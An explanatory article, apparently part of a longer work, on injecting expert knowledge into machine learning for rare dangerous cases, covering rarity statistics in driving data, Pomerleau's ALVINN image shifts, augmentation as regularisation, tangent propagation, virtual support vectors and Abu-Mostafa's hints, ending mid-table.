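# Expert knowledge as training examples for rare dangerous situations in machine learning

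## Why dangerous cases are missing from training data

In machine learning, engineers make computer programs from examples instead of writing out rules. To make a program that drives a car or reads an X-ray, they collect thousands or millions of recorded cases, often with the right answer attached, and a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose program (the model) until its answers match. This works well when there are many records, but badly for dangerous situations, which are so rare that the records contain few or none. Experts often know what such a situation would look like and what to do in it, and since the late 1980s researchers have tried to get that knowledge into models. Some construct training examples of situations nobody recorded, some change what training penalises, and some build rules into the model itself.

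### How a model learns from examples

Take a model that chooses a car's speed from the picture in its front camera. One training example consists of a picture and a label, here the speed that a careful human driver chose at that moment. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start these numbers are arbitrary, and so are the speeds that come out. Training needs a measure of how wrong the speeds are, and this measure is the loss. If the driver went at 30 km/h and the model's output is 35, a common choice of loss is the squared difference, 25. The training procedure works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It goes through the whole collection in this way many times, usually in small batches, and the quantity it drives down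 is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the loss on a single example.

A low average loss on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Engineers want generalisation, which means low loss on cases outside the training examples. They estimate it by holding back some examples as a test set and measuring the loss on them after training. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states the assumption behind this method, which is that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The training distribution is the range of cases on which a model was trained, together with how often each kind occurs. If the model is used on cases from a different distribution,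 a good test score guarantees nothing about them without a further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

### New cases and new kinds of case

Almost no picture from a car's camera exactly matches an earlier one, but most are of a familiar kind. A grey van waiting at a junction in drizzle resembles thousands of recorded vans at junctions, and a well-trained model can usually apply what it learned from them. But if the training data contains no loose animals on fast roads, training never adjusted the model's parameters to give a sensible answer when a horse gallops towards the car on a motorway. Such a case is out-of-distribution, meaning that cases of its kind are absent or nearly absent from the training distribution.

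*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that usage of the term varies. Some authors require only that a system perform well on unfamiliar input, while others also require it to detect that the input is unfamiliar. Whether a case counts as unfamiliar also depends on how one categorizes it. "A person enters the road" is common in driving records, but "a child runs out after a ball" may be missing, even though both phrases can describe the same event.

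When a hazard is rare in the training data, the standard correction is to multiply the loss on each example by the ratio of the case's frequency in use to its frequency in training, as *Dive into Deep Learning* explains in its section "Environment and Distribution Shift". A hazard that makes up 1 in 100,000 training cases but 1 in 1,000 cases in use would get a weight of 100. This correction doesn't work for a hazard that is absent from the training data, because the ratio is infinite and there is no example to apply it to.

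Theoretical work confirms that more data alone does not close this gap. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) describes prediction outside the range of the training data as an ill-posed problem unless one assumes something about how that outside region is connected to the training data. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner may draw on infinitely many possible training points and still fail if none of them falls where two candidate functions disagree and the later evaluation tests that disagreement.

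*Into the danger zone* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. It proves that learning can succeed far beyond the training range when the target function is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. The estimators in the proofs also need an estimate of the region where the test cases will lie. Both requirements are prior knowledge that somebody must have before extrapolation is safe. Good driving is probably not smooth in this sense at the moments that matter, since a small change in the scene can change the right action from "continue" to "brake hard".

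### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose that a hazard appears in 1 of every 100,000 cases, and that engineers collect 100,000 independent examples. On average the collection holds one instance. The chance that it holds none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

or about 37%. There is another 37% chance of exactly one instance, and only about 8% of such collections would contain three or more. To have a 95% chance of catching the hazard even once, the engineers need about 300,000 examples. The requirement grows in step with the rarity:

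| Frequency of the hazard | Chance that 100,000 examples lack it | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | under 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.9% | 300 million |

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that frames are independent. Consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 100,000 of them contain much less variety than 100,000 frames taken on separate occasions.

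The test set offers no protection because it comes from the same source as the training data. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 situations, a model that always fails on it but handles everything else correctly is 99.999% accurate. A test set of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of the hazard, in which case the model scores 100%. Yet a fleet that meets ten million situations a day would encounter the hazard about 100 times a day.

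If a thousand different hazards each occur once in 100,000 cases, together they make up 1% of everything the model meets, but a collection of 100,000 examples will lack about 368 of them. The collection's coverage, meaning the share of dangerous situations the model may meet that the examples represent, is then about 63%. If each hazard is ten times rarer, coverage falls to roughly 10%. These figures assume that the hazards can be listed. In practice nobody has the full list, so the true coverage of a real collection is unknown.

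Even when the training data includes a dangerous case, the model may learn little from it. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, two engineers who work on testing self-driving cars, write that the valuable information is buried under normal data. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate which way to move the parameters. With batches of 256, our hazard, which occurs once in 100,000 examples, appears in about one batch in 390, and all the other batches add noise. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the direction, one that averages over all examples and one that counts only the safety-critical ones. If the ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is larger by at least the inverse of the hazard's frequency, here a factor of 100,000. The proof also assumes that the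 size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, so the exact factor is less certain than the finding that the variance is larger. They add that existing remedies for unbalanced data can handle ratios up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception for driving often exceeds a million to 1.

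### Why more recording may not help

Large companies record more driving to capture rare situations, but even a very large log yields few of them. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), engineers at the self-driving car company Waymo searched a log of 6,391,012 miles for rare and challenging scenarios such as construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the log. Such a search can find only situations that match its criteria and that the cars actually encountered.

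Most of these scenarios are also far milder than fatal crashes. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of their analysis, it takes about 100 million miles of driving to record one fatal crash at the safety level of human drivers. At that rate, a log the size of Waymo's would have about a 6% chance of containing one. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each further hour of driving mostly adds more common scenes, so each additional rare event is harder to collect than the last.

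For a rich company, cost is a smaller problem than people's tendency to avoid danger early. Drivers slow down well before a situation becomes critical, so the records contain few critical situations. Liu and Feng observe that a safer system produces fewer safety-critical events to learn from, so improvement makes the shortage worse. When the records do include an accident, the driver's action may be one that a model should not copy. Liu and Feng therefore want training data to include near-misses as well as crashes, so that a model can learn from successful escapes as well as failures.

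Researchers can rarely stage the missing events. They may not, for example, send a child into traffic to record what happens. In *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from a German research consortium, Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) cite both ethics and cost as reasons for the gap. They consider it infeasible to find a dataset in which the recording car is about to hit another road user, and recommend using simulated scenes to fill the gap.

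Some dangers are missing because they had not yet arisen when the data was recorded. A street recording from 2010 contains no shared electric scooters, however many hours it runs. Driving is the best-documented example of a field where data on dangerous cases is scarce, but Liu and Feng find the same problem in diagnosing rare diseases and in checking systems that keep aircraft from colliding.

### Where expert knowledge can enter

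Suppose an expert wants the speed-choosing model to slow the car when a ball rolls into the street from between parked cars. A child may run after the ball, so a good driver slows down at once, before any child is in view. If the recorded drives contain no such ball, the expert can add this knowledge in three places: the training examples, the loss and the structure of the model.

The expert's team takes recorded pictures of streets with parked cars, inserts a ball into each, and changes the label from the 45 km/h that the driver drove to 15 km/h. These virtual examples are built from knowledge of the task rather than observed. The method changes neither the loss nor the model, so it is easy to combine with any kind of model. The team also decides how common the hazard is in the training data. If it adds 1,000 such pictures to 100,000 recorded ones, about 1% of the pictures contain a ball.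 If real balls appear in 1 of 100,000 street scenes, that is nearly a thousand times too often, and the model may learn to brake too readily.

Working on the loss, the team writes the rule as a penalty. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a widely used survey of the field, give the general form. Training looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i).$$

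The first term is the ordinary loss against the labels. The second, $R$, is regularisation, which favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The third measures how badly the output violates what the expert knows, and the $\lambda$ factors set the weight of each term. For the ball, $L_k$ could be the number of km/h by which the chosen speed exceeds 15 whenever a ball is in the street, and zero otherwise. An output of 45 would then give a penalty of 30.

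This penalty term contains no label $y_i$, so nobody has to specify the exact right speed, but it does need inputs to which the rule applies. If no training picture contains a ball, the penalty is zero on every picture and has no effect, so the team still has to construct pictures with balls. The method of hints developed around this connection between rules and examples. It teaches a model known properties of the right answer through examples that test for them.

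To build the rule into the model's structure, the team adds a component that detects balls and connects it to the output so that the speed can never exceed 15 km/h while the detector is active. Training can adjust everything else but cannot remove the cap. An older and less strict method uses expert rules to set a network's initial connections. A cap is stronger than a penalty, which training can override if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by enough. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for equations of physics, calling penalties soft bias and structural constraints hard bias. A strict cap can be harmful when the rule has exceptions. With a lorry close behind, sudden braking for a ball may cause the worse accident, and Wörmann and colleagues mention both rear-end collisions from hard braking and situations in which safety requires breaking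 a rule. The cap also depends on the detector, which has to learn from pictures of balls.

The threefold division follows *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (2021), in which Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues sort methods by whether they change the input data, the loss function or the model. They expect practitioners to combine these methods. Their changes to the input are mostly richer descriptions of existing cases, while von Rueden and colleagues also count simulated cases as training data. The scheme of von Rueden and colleagues has a fourth entry point, a check that discards or flags any of the finished model's outputs that contradict known constraints. This check can stop a bad action, but it doesn't make the model better at handling the case. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) still uses these four entry points.

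### What must hold for a constructed example to help

A training picture with an inserted ball prevents an accident only if several conditions hold, and any of them can fail on its own. One is that the expert foresaw the danger. A team that thought of balls may not have thought of a runaway pram, so constructed examples improve coverage only for dangers someone thought of, unless the model generalizes to similar ones.

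The example must also resemble the real situation in the ways that matter. A ball that casts no shadow and hangs slightly above the asphalt may look close enough to a human viewer, but the model may still treat it as a different kind of object from a real ball on the road.

A model may also learn the wrong lesson from constructed examples. If the intended lesson is "slow down for balls" but every inserted ball has the same faint cut-out edge, "slow down for cut-out edges" fits the examples equally well. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned the texture. The textbook does not name the company, so the story is better as an illustration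 than as evidence, but it shows why constructed test cases cannot establish that constructed training cases are sound when both come from the same tool. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reports that the field still lacks standard ways to measure how much of the danger generated cases cover, how realistic they are and whether they make driving safer.

Finally, the retrained model must still perform well in ordinary situations. Wörmann and colleagues warn that added knowledge narrows the range of solutions open to the model, and that developers have to choose the balance carefully. That balance is delicate for rare hazards. If a real ball appears in 1 of 100,000 scenes and the retrained model brakes without cause in 1 of 1,000, it makes about a hundred needless stops for every ball.

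## Shifted road images and how virtual examples work, 1988 to 1998

In the late 1980s Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had a converted Chevrolet van, the Navlab, that a computer could steer. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, trained a small neural network to drive it and called the system ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. ALVINN is a well-documented early case of dangerous situations missing from the training data, because a careful driver produces almost no pictures of the road from a van drifting towards its edge.

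### Simulated roads

The first ALVINN network received a video image reduced to 30 by 32 brightness values, along with a coarse image from a laser range finder. Its output was a row of 45 units that represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN*, his 1988 paper on this version, that he did not train on real pictures because he would have needed a great many, taken under all sorts of conditions, and would have had to collect them again after any change in the camera's position.

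So Pomerleau wrote a program that drew roads. According to his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), it had nearly 200 adjustable settings, including the road's width and curvature, the shadows, the obstacles and the position of the camera. Because the program placed the road, it could also calculate the correct steering direction for each scene, so every training example was a virtual example.

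Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 such scenes. On new scenes from the same program, its answer fell within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. The network, which had never trained on a real picture, then steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, initially at half a metre per second.

The network gave confused outputs at sharp curves when the simulated roads used to train it curved less than the test road. Pomerleau could have added sharper curves, but he judged that simulating multi-lane roads or open ground would need a prohibitively complex program. The 1,200 simple scenes had already taken about six hours to compute. Developers of self-driving cars returned to generated scenes three decades later, with far better generators.

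### Learning from a driver who makes no mistakes

The next version of the network learned by imitating a human driver. Each camera picture was an input, and the driver's steering direction at that moment was its label. The network shrank to 960 inputs, 5 units in the middle layer and 30 outputs.

A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training data had no pictures taken off-centre and no labels for steering back. When the network drove, its small errors carried the van away from the centre, where the camera took pictures unlike any in training. The training pictures were also monotonous. If the training drive ended with a long straight, the network adjusted to straight road and lost what it had learned about curves.

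Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But somebody would have had to switch learning off while the van left the centre and on while it returned, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, which takes time and is dangerous in traffic.

Pomerleau decided to compute what the camera would have recorded from a different position. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes how the software turned each camera picture into 14 more, in which the van appears to be further left or right and to point in a slightly different direction. The thesis gives the full procedure.

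For each new picture, the software picks a random sideways shift of up to 0.6 metres and a random rotation of up to 6 degrees. For each pixel in the new picture, it works out which point on the ground the pixel would show from the new position, finds that point in the original picture and copies its brightness. This assumes that the ground is flat. Gentle hills have little effect on the result, but an obstacle standing up from the road would be distorted.

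The label has to change as well, because a van that stands too far right should steer left. Pomerleau used a simple model of steering called pure pursuit, in which the driver always heads for a point in the middle of the road a fixed distance $l$ ahead. He set $l$ to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds. The arc that the person actually drove determines the target point, and the new label is the arc that leads to the same point from the shifted position. Its radius is

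$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}, \qquad d = \cos\theta\,(d_p + s + l\tan\theta).$$

Here $s$ is the shift, $\theta$ the rotation, and $d$ the distance by which the shifted van would miss the target if it drove straight ahead. The term $d_p$ is the corresponding distance for the van in its real position.

Suppose the driver is going straight, so that $d_p = 0$, and the target lies 20 metres ahead. If a shifted copy of the image places the van half a metre too far right, its label becomes a gentle left turn with a radius of about 400 metres. If the van also points 6 degrees to the right, the radius drops to about 79 metres.

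Pomerleau compared this rule with published measurements of human drivers. Drivers who were one metre off course corrected with a turning radius between 511 and 1,194 metres, and the rule gives 594. When their heading was off by one degree, they used a radius between 719 and 970 metres, and the rule gives 945. Both values are within the human range, though near its ends.

The 14 constructed examples and the real one then replace 15 old examples in a store of 200. The software selects the ones to replace so that the average steering direction in the store stays close to straight ahead. This rule uses a second piece of expert knowledge, that left and right turns are about equally common in the long run. After one round of training on all 200 examples, the software takes the next camera picture. Each cycle lasted about 2.5 seconds, and the network could steer after roughly 100 cycles, or four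 minutes of driving.

Pomerleau found the size of the shifts by trial and error. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes seven shifts to each side, in fixed steps of 0.25 metres up to 1.75 metres, without rotation. The 1990 paper uses random shifts of up to 1.25 metres, and the maximum in the thesis is less than half of that.

### A false cue, and a test on the road

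When the software shifts a picture, a strip along one edge shows ground that the camera never recorded. Pomerleau's first program filled each missing pixel by copying the nearest recorded point on the ground. This smeared any painted line that ran into the strip sideways. Both the length of the smear and the correct steering direction depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. Because real pictures contain no smears, the network drove badly.

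The second program extended lines and road edges parallel to the direction of travel, as they usually run on real roads. Pomerleau trained one network with each method and tested both on 100 real pictures. The average error was 3.5 output units with the first method, which left smears, and 2.2 with the second. Both networks used the same recorded pictures and steering rule, so the difference came from how the software filled the strip at the edge of the shifted pictures.

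He also tested on the road whether the shifted pictures helped. Three networks trained on the same 150 metres of a paved bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn, and then drove another 100 metres of the path at 4 miles per hour. All three trained on the same number of pictures, so the network with shifted copies had a fifteenth as many real pictures as the network without them.

| Training | Average position | Spread (standard deviation) |
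|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures only | drove off the right side of the road | – |
| With shifted copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| With shifted copies and the store of 200 examples | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

A spread of 62.7 cm is large for this van, which had about 17 cm of clearance on each side on the campus path where ALVINN did much of its driving. The path averaged 2.9 metres wide, and the van was 2.55 metres wide.

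The shifted copies clearly made the difference between leaving the road and following it, but the test doesn't show why. Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to the long right turn at the end of training, which left it biased to the right. The copies corrected for that by adding variety, and they also taught recovery from the edge of the road. A fourth network, trained with the store of examples but no shifted copies, would have helped to separate these two effects. Each network was also tested on only one short drive.

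### Guardrails and bridges

Shifted copies show the road from new positions, but everything in them comes from the original picture. This became a problem on the highway, where ALVINN trained on two miles of road with grass along the left side. The grass in the corner of the picture grew and shrank as the van moved sideways, so the network came to rely on it. When a guardrail covered the grass, the average steering error more than doubled.

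More driving would probably not have fixed this, and the reason applies to rare hazards in general. Pomerleau points out that a network can lower its total error by using the grass even if training includes a few bridges without any. Suppose that relying on the grass lowers the loss by 0.1 units on each of 999 ordinary pictures and raises it by 50 units on the one picture of a bridge. The total loss still falls by about 50 units, so the network learns to rely on the grass.

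A standard remedy at the time was to add independent random noise to every pixel, so that the network could not depend on accidental details. Pomerleau tried several noise levels, and each made the driving worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more.

He then designed the noise using what he knew about roads. Whole objects, such as barriers and passing cars, come and go along a highway. They appear as connected patches of fairly even brightness, mostly towards the sides of the picture. So three out of four times that the software showed the network a training picture, it added one such patch or recoloured an existing one, usually near an upper corner, and left the steering label unchanged. The trained network relied mainly on the line along the left edge of its lane, and it steered about as well on pictures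 with guardrails as on pictures without them. Its best run on the highway was 21.2 miles. The network trained without these added patches had driven about 4 miles before it swerved at a bridge with concrete barriers.

These figures come from the best runs on an open road, so the exact ratio means little. But patches that looked only roughly like guardrails were enough to teach the network not to rely on the side of the picture.

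### Why a transformed copy penalises slope

Data augmentation is the current name for making extra training examples by transforming recorded ones and either keeping the label or adjusting it by a known rule. Besides adding to the training data, the transformed examples act mathematically like a regularisation term in the loss.

Take the simple case in which the label stays the same. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small shift. Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its label, $f$ for the model, and $g(x,a)$ for the picture after a shift of size $a$, so that $g(x,0)=x$. The squared error on the shifted copy splits exactly into three parts:

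$$\big(f(g(x,a))-y\big)^2 = \big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \big(f(g(x,a))-f(x)\big)^2 + 2\big(f(x)-y\big)\big(f(g(x,a))-f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original picture. The second, which contains no label, is the squared change in the output when the picture shifts.

Now let the shifts be small and random, with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Write $h(a)$ for $f(g(x,a))$, the output as a function of the shift. For small $a$,

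$$h(a) - h(0) \approx a\,h'(0) + \tfrac12 a^2 h''(0),$$

where $h'(0)$ is the slope of the output along the shift and $h''(0)$ its curvature. Putting this into the equation above and averaging over the shifts removes every term with a single $a$, since those average to zero, and turns $a^2$ into $\sigma^2$. What remains is

$$\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \sigma^2\,h'(0)^2 + \sigma^2\big(f(x)-y\big)h''(0).$$

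The middle term penalizes slope. If a one-pixel shift changes the network's score by 0.2, shifts with a standard deviation of one pixel add 0.04 to the average loss, and shifts with a standard deviation of two pixels add 0.16.

The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows that it is negligible next to the slope penalty when $\sigma$ is small. A flexible enough model trained without shifts would output the average of each picture's labels. The penalty moves the best model away from that average only by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the last term multiplies this gap by another $\sigma^2$. The result holds even if individual labels vary widely, because only their average matters.

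Bishop's analysis covers independent noise on every input, which penalises the slope in all directions at once, as in Tikhonov regularisation, an older mathematical technique that penalises steep or rough functions. This probably explains Pomerleau's bad experience with random noise. If a network takes its steering signal from the average brightness of a patch of $n$ pixels, each pixel has a weight of $1/n$, and the sum of the squared slopes is $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. The penalty for using a lane marking of 20 pixels is therefore ten times the penalty for using a patch of grass of 200 pixels, so noise pushes the network towards using the grass.

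Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* extends the result to shifts, rotations, changes of scale and similar transformations. The penalty then applies only to the slope of the network's output along the path that the transformation traces, so the output can still change sharply in other directions. Leen also observes that the spread of the shifts sets the strength of the penalty, so there is no separate weight to choose. The squared change in output closely resembles a penalty in Yaser Abu-Mostafa's method of hints that can be computed without the correct label.

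For ALVINN the label changes with the shift, so the same algebra gives a different penalty. If the correct answer should change at a rate $k$, the term $h'(0)^2$ becomes $(h'(0)-k)^2$, and training pushes the slope towards $k$ instead of zero. In the example with a target 20 metres ahead, the curvature of the steering arc (one divided by its radius) should change by 0.005 per metre for every metre of sideways shift. The network learns that rate from the shifted pictures, without anyone specifying how a road looks.

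The approximation needs small transformations that average out to no change, a flexible model and plenty of data. Leen stresses that it breaks down when the distortions are enlarged to strengthen the penalty, because the neglected terms in $\sigma^4$ start to matter. Suppose a network's score for a digit stays constant for shifts of up to two pixels and drops sharply at three. The slope at zero shift is zero, so the slope penalty is also zero, but a copy shifted by three pixels produces a large loss. ALVINN's shifts of half a metre or more on a narrow path were hardly small in this sense, so the formula describes them only loosely. Leen also limits the equivalence to the best solution, which the two methods may reach by very different routes and in very different amounts of time.

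### Training the slope directly

If small distortions amount to a penalty on slope, a programmer can leave out the copies and write the penalty into the loss. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, did this at AT&T Bell Laboratories and the University of Caen in the early 1990s. They first compute how a picture changes under a tiny transformation. For rotation, they rotate the picture by a very small angle, subtract the original pixel by pixel and divide by the angle. The result, which they call the tangent vector, gives the direction in which the picture starts to move. Training then minimises

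$$E + \mu \sum_i \left(K_i - \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right)^2,$$

where $E$ is the ordinary loss, $\partial f/\partial a_i$ is the actual slope of the output along transformation $i$, and $K_i$ is the slope that the expert wants. For digits $K_i$ is zero. The factor $\mu$ sets the weight of the expert's knowledge, which the programmer can now choose separately from the size of any distortion.

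Simard and colleagues objected that anyone using distorted copies has to decide how large the distortions should be and how many to make. Their more serious objection was that a slightly distorted picture is almost the same as the original, so each copy adds little information and training is slow. They compared distorted copies with the penalty method on a small artificial task, a curve with three flat stretches. The penalty method reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through its training data, while the distorted copies needed 8,000. Its passes were also a little faster, which made it about ten times faster overall. The task has a single input and was designed to show this advantage, so the result is weak evidence of the speedup on pictures.

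Slopes are useful here because small transformations combine by addition. If a network's output barely changes under small horizontal and vertical shifts, it also barely changes under small diagonal ones. Six basic transformations cover every small linear distortion of a flat picture. Expert knowledge added this way therefore extends beyond the cases the expert wrote down, as long as the distortions stay small. They must also stay small because large distortions can change the correct label, as when a 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9.

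### Mirror images

Some expert knowledge concerns changes that cannot be small, such as mirroring an image. Many objects, including faces, are roughly symmetrical, so the mirror image of a face turned to the left is a good picture of the same face turned to the right. Mirroring a face seen exactly from the front adds nothing, because the result repeats the original. Tangent propagation does not apply to mirroring because it relies on small changes, but mirrored images can still be used as training examples.

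Niyogi, Girosi and Poggio (1998), in *Incorporating prior information in machine learning by creating virtual examples*, show that virtual examples are in some contexts mathematically equivalent to a regulariser. For mirror symmetry the reasoning is short, and it needs no approximation. Consider a method that minimises

$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|^2,$$

where $\|f\|$ measures how rough the function is. Assume that this measure treats left and right alike and that there is always exactly one best function, as is true of several classical methods. Now add the mirror image of every example, with the same label. If somebody exchanged left and right everywhere, the set of examples would stay the same and so would the roughness. The mirrored version of the best function must therefore be just as good as the best function. As there is only one best function, the two are identical,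 and $f$ gives the same answer for every picture and its mirror image. Training on the original examples, with half the value of $\lambda$ and only symmetrical functions allowed, leads to exactly the same result.

Girosi and Chan (1995), in *Prior knowledge and the creation of "virtual" examples for RBF networks*, had earlier treated a function with radial symmetry, whose value depends only on the distance from a centre. They describe two solutions, which are to build the symmetry into the network or to train an ordinary network with virtual examples. Virtual examples are at a disadvantage here because a circle has infinitely many rotations, so a finite number of copies only partly enforces the symmetry, whereas a mirror symmetry needs just one copy of each example.

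The symmetry in the mirror case holds everywhere, even far from any example, which the slope penalty does not achieve. But it only relates the answer for a picture to the answer for its mirror image, and if neither resembles anything in the training data, both answers can be wrong in the same way. The argument also fails for networks like ALVINN, whose training can end in many different functions. Niyogi and colleagues also warn that making virtual examples for real recognition tasks is "highly nontrivial".

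### Virtual support vectors

Transforming every example takes a lot of computation, and many of the copies are wasted on cases the model already handles easily. A support vector machine offers a way to choose which examples to transform. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the examples on either side. Only the examples on or near that margin, called the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies, so training again without the others would produce the same result.

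In 1996, Burges and Schölkopf's *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* used shifted images to improve the recognition of handwritten digits. They trained a support vector machine on 60,000 digits, shifted each of its support vectors by one pixel in four directions, and trained a second machine on the shifted copies alone. The error on 10,000 test digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%, or about 40 fewer errors. The gain varied by digit, as the part of the system that picks out 2s went from 34 errors to 23, while the part for 4s made 30 errors both times.

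Training took twice as long in total. Many of the copies became support vectors, so the second machine had more than twice as many as the first and took about twice as long to classify a digit. Burges and Schölkopf recovered the speed with a compressed version that made 1.1% errors. The best neural network of the time still did better, with 0.7% errors. In 2002 Chapelle and Schölkopf improved on virtual support vectors by building the invariance into the machine's measure of similarity (*Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*).

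### How far the constraint reaches

Averaged over the whole training distribution, the slope penalty is

$$\sigma^2 \int p(x)\,h_x'(0)^2\,dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is how often pictures like $x$ occur in the recorded data and $h_x'(0)$ is the slope at that picture. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the penalty is zero whatever the function does there. The network may still behave well in such a region, and researchers have tested this on deep networks since 2018, but nothing in the training loss requires it.

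This method alone does not help with rarity, because it multiplies every picture by the same factor. If a hazard appears in 1 of 100,000 recorded pictures and the software makes 14 copies of each, the hazard still appears in 1 of 100,000 pictures in the enlarged collection. To increase that share, somebody has to turn ordinary pictures into dangerous ones, as ALVINN's shifts did for a van near the edge of the road.

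ALVINN failed mostly in situations that its transformed training images did not cover. Pomerleau describes a network trained on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It learned to steer by the ditch and drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side. Shifting the images by a metre or so could not put the ditch on the other side of the road, although mirroring them and reversing the steering would have. The record run of 21.2 miles ended where the width of the road changed.

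Snow is the most telling case because Pomerleau knew of a remedy but gave it up. In the processed pictures, a road normally looks brighter than its surroundings, but in snow it looks darker. A network trained without snow could not drive in snow, and vice versa. Pomerleau notes that inverting the brightness of some training pictures would have covered both conditions. His early simulated scenes had included both dark and bright roads, and a single network had learned to follow both. He abandoned this approach because training took much longer and the reversal in brightness was so rare, and he trained separate networks for different conditions instead.

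## Learning from hints, 1990 to 1996

Pomerleau could label every shifted picture because his steering formula gave the right answer for it. Experts often know less than that. A loan officer may be sure that a higher salary never makes an applicant a worse risk, all else being equal, without knowing how likely a particular applicant is to default. A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) worked out how a model can learn from such partial knowledge. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who led the group, began with invariances in 1990 and set out the general method in 1993 in *A Method for Learning from Hints*.

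### What counts as a hint

A hint is a known property of the target function $f$, the function that always gives the right answer. Abu-Mostafa's only requirement is that $f$ passes a test that can also be applied to other functions. Formally, a hint is a set of functions that contains $f$. If an engineer knows that $f$ is odd, meaning that $f(-x) = -f(x)$ for every input $x$, the hint is the set of all odd functions. Steering has this kind of property because mirroring the road should reverse the steering direction. If there are two hints, $f$ must belong to both sets.

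Regularisation also narrows the choice of functions, but Abu-Mostafa points out in *How Hints Affect Learning*, his final report to the US Air Force, that its restrictions aren't based on known facts about $f$ and so may exclude $f$ itself. A penalty on steep functions, for example, could rule out a driving model that switches abruptly from cruising to hard braking. True hints can't exclude $f$, however many the engineer adds, because $f$ satisfies all of them.

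Abu-Mostafa offers his method of teaching hints by examples for the many properties that nobody knows how to build in. He does not recommend it when there is a more direct way, and he concedes that direct implementation, where feasible, gives the full benefit of the hint. For example, an engineer who knows that an object's position in the picture is irrelevant can centre every object before the picture reaches the model, or design the model so that position cannot affect its output.

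### From a property to an error

Training works by reducing a number, so each hint must be expressed as one. For a hint $H_m$, the engineer chooses a way to generate examples and a measure $e_m$ of how badly the current model $g$ disagrees with an example. For oddness, an example is a pair of inputs $x$ and $-x$, and a suitable measure is $(g(x)+g(-x))^2$. If the model's outputs are 0.5 and −0.3, the error is 0.04. The model's error on the hint, $E_m$, is the average of $e_m$ over all the examples the engineer might generate. The training program estimates this average from a batch of examples.

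Abu-Mostafa gives measures for four common types of hint:

| Hint | Known property | Error on one example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | $f(x) = f(x')$ for certain pairs | $(g(x)-g(x'))^2$ |
| Monotonicity | $f(x) \le f(x')$ for certain pairs | $(g(x)-g(x'))^2$ if $g(x) > g(x')$, otherwise 0 |
| Approximation | $f(x)$ lies between $a_x$ and $b_x$ | $(g(x)-a_x)^2$ if $g(x)$ is too low, $(g(x)-b_x)^2$ if it is too high, otherwise 0 |
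| Binary | $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1 | $g(x)\,(1-g(x))$ |

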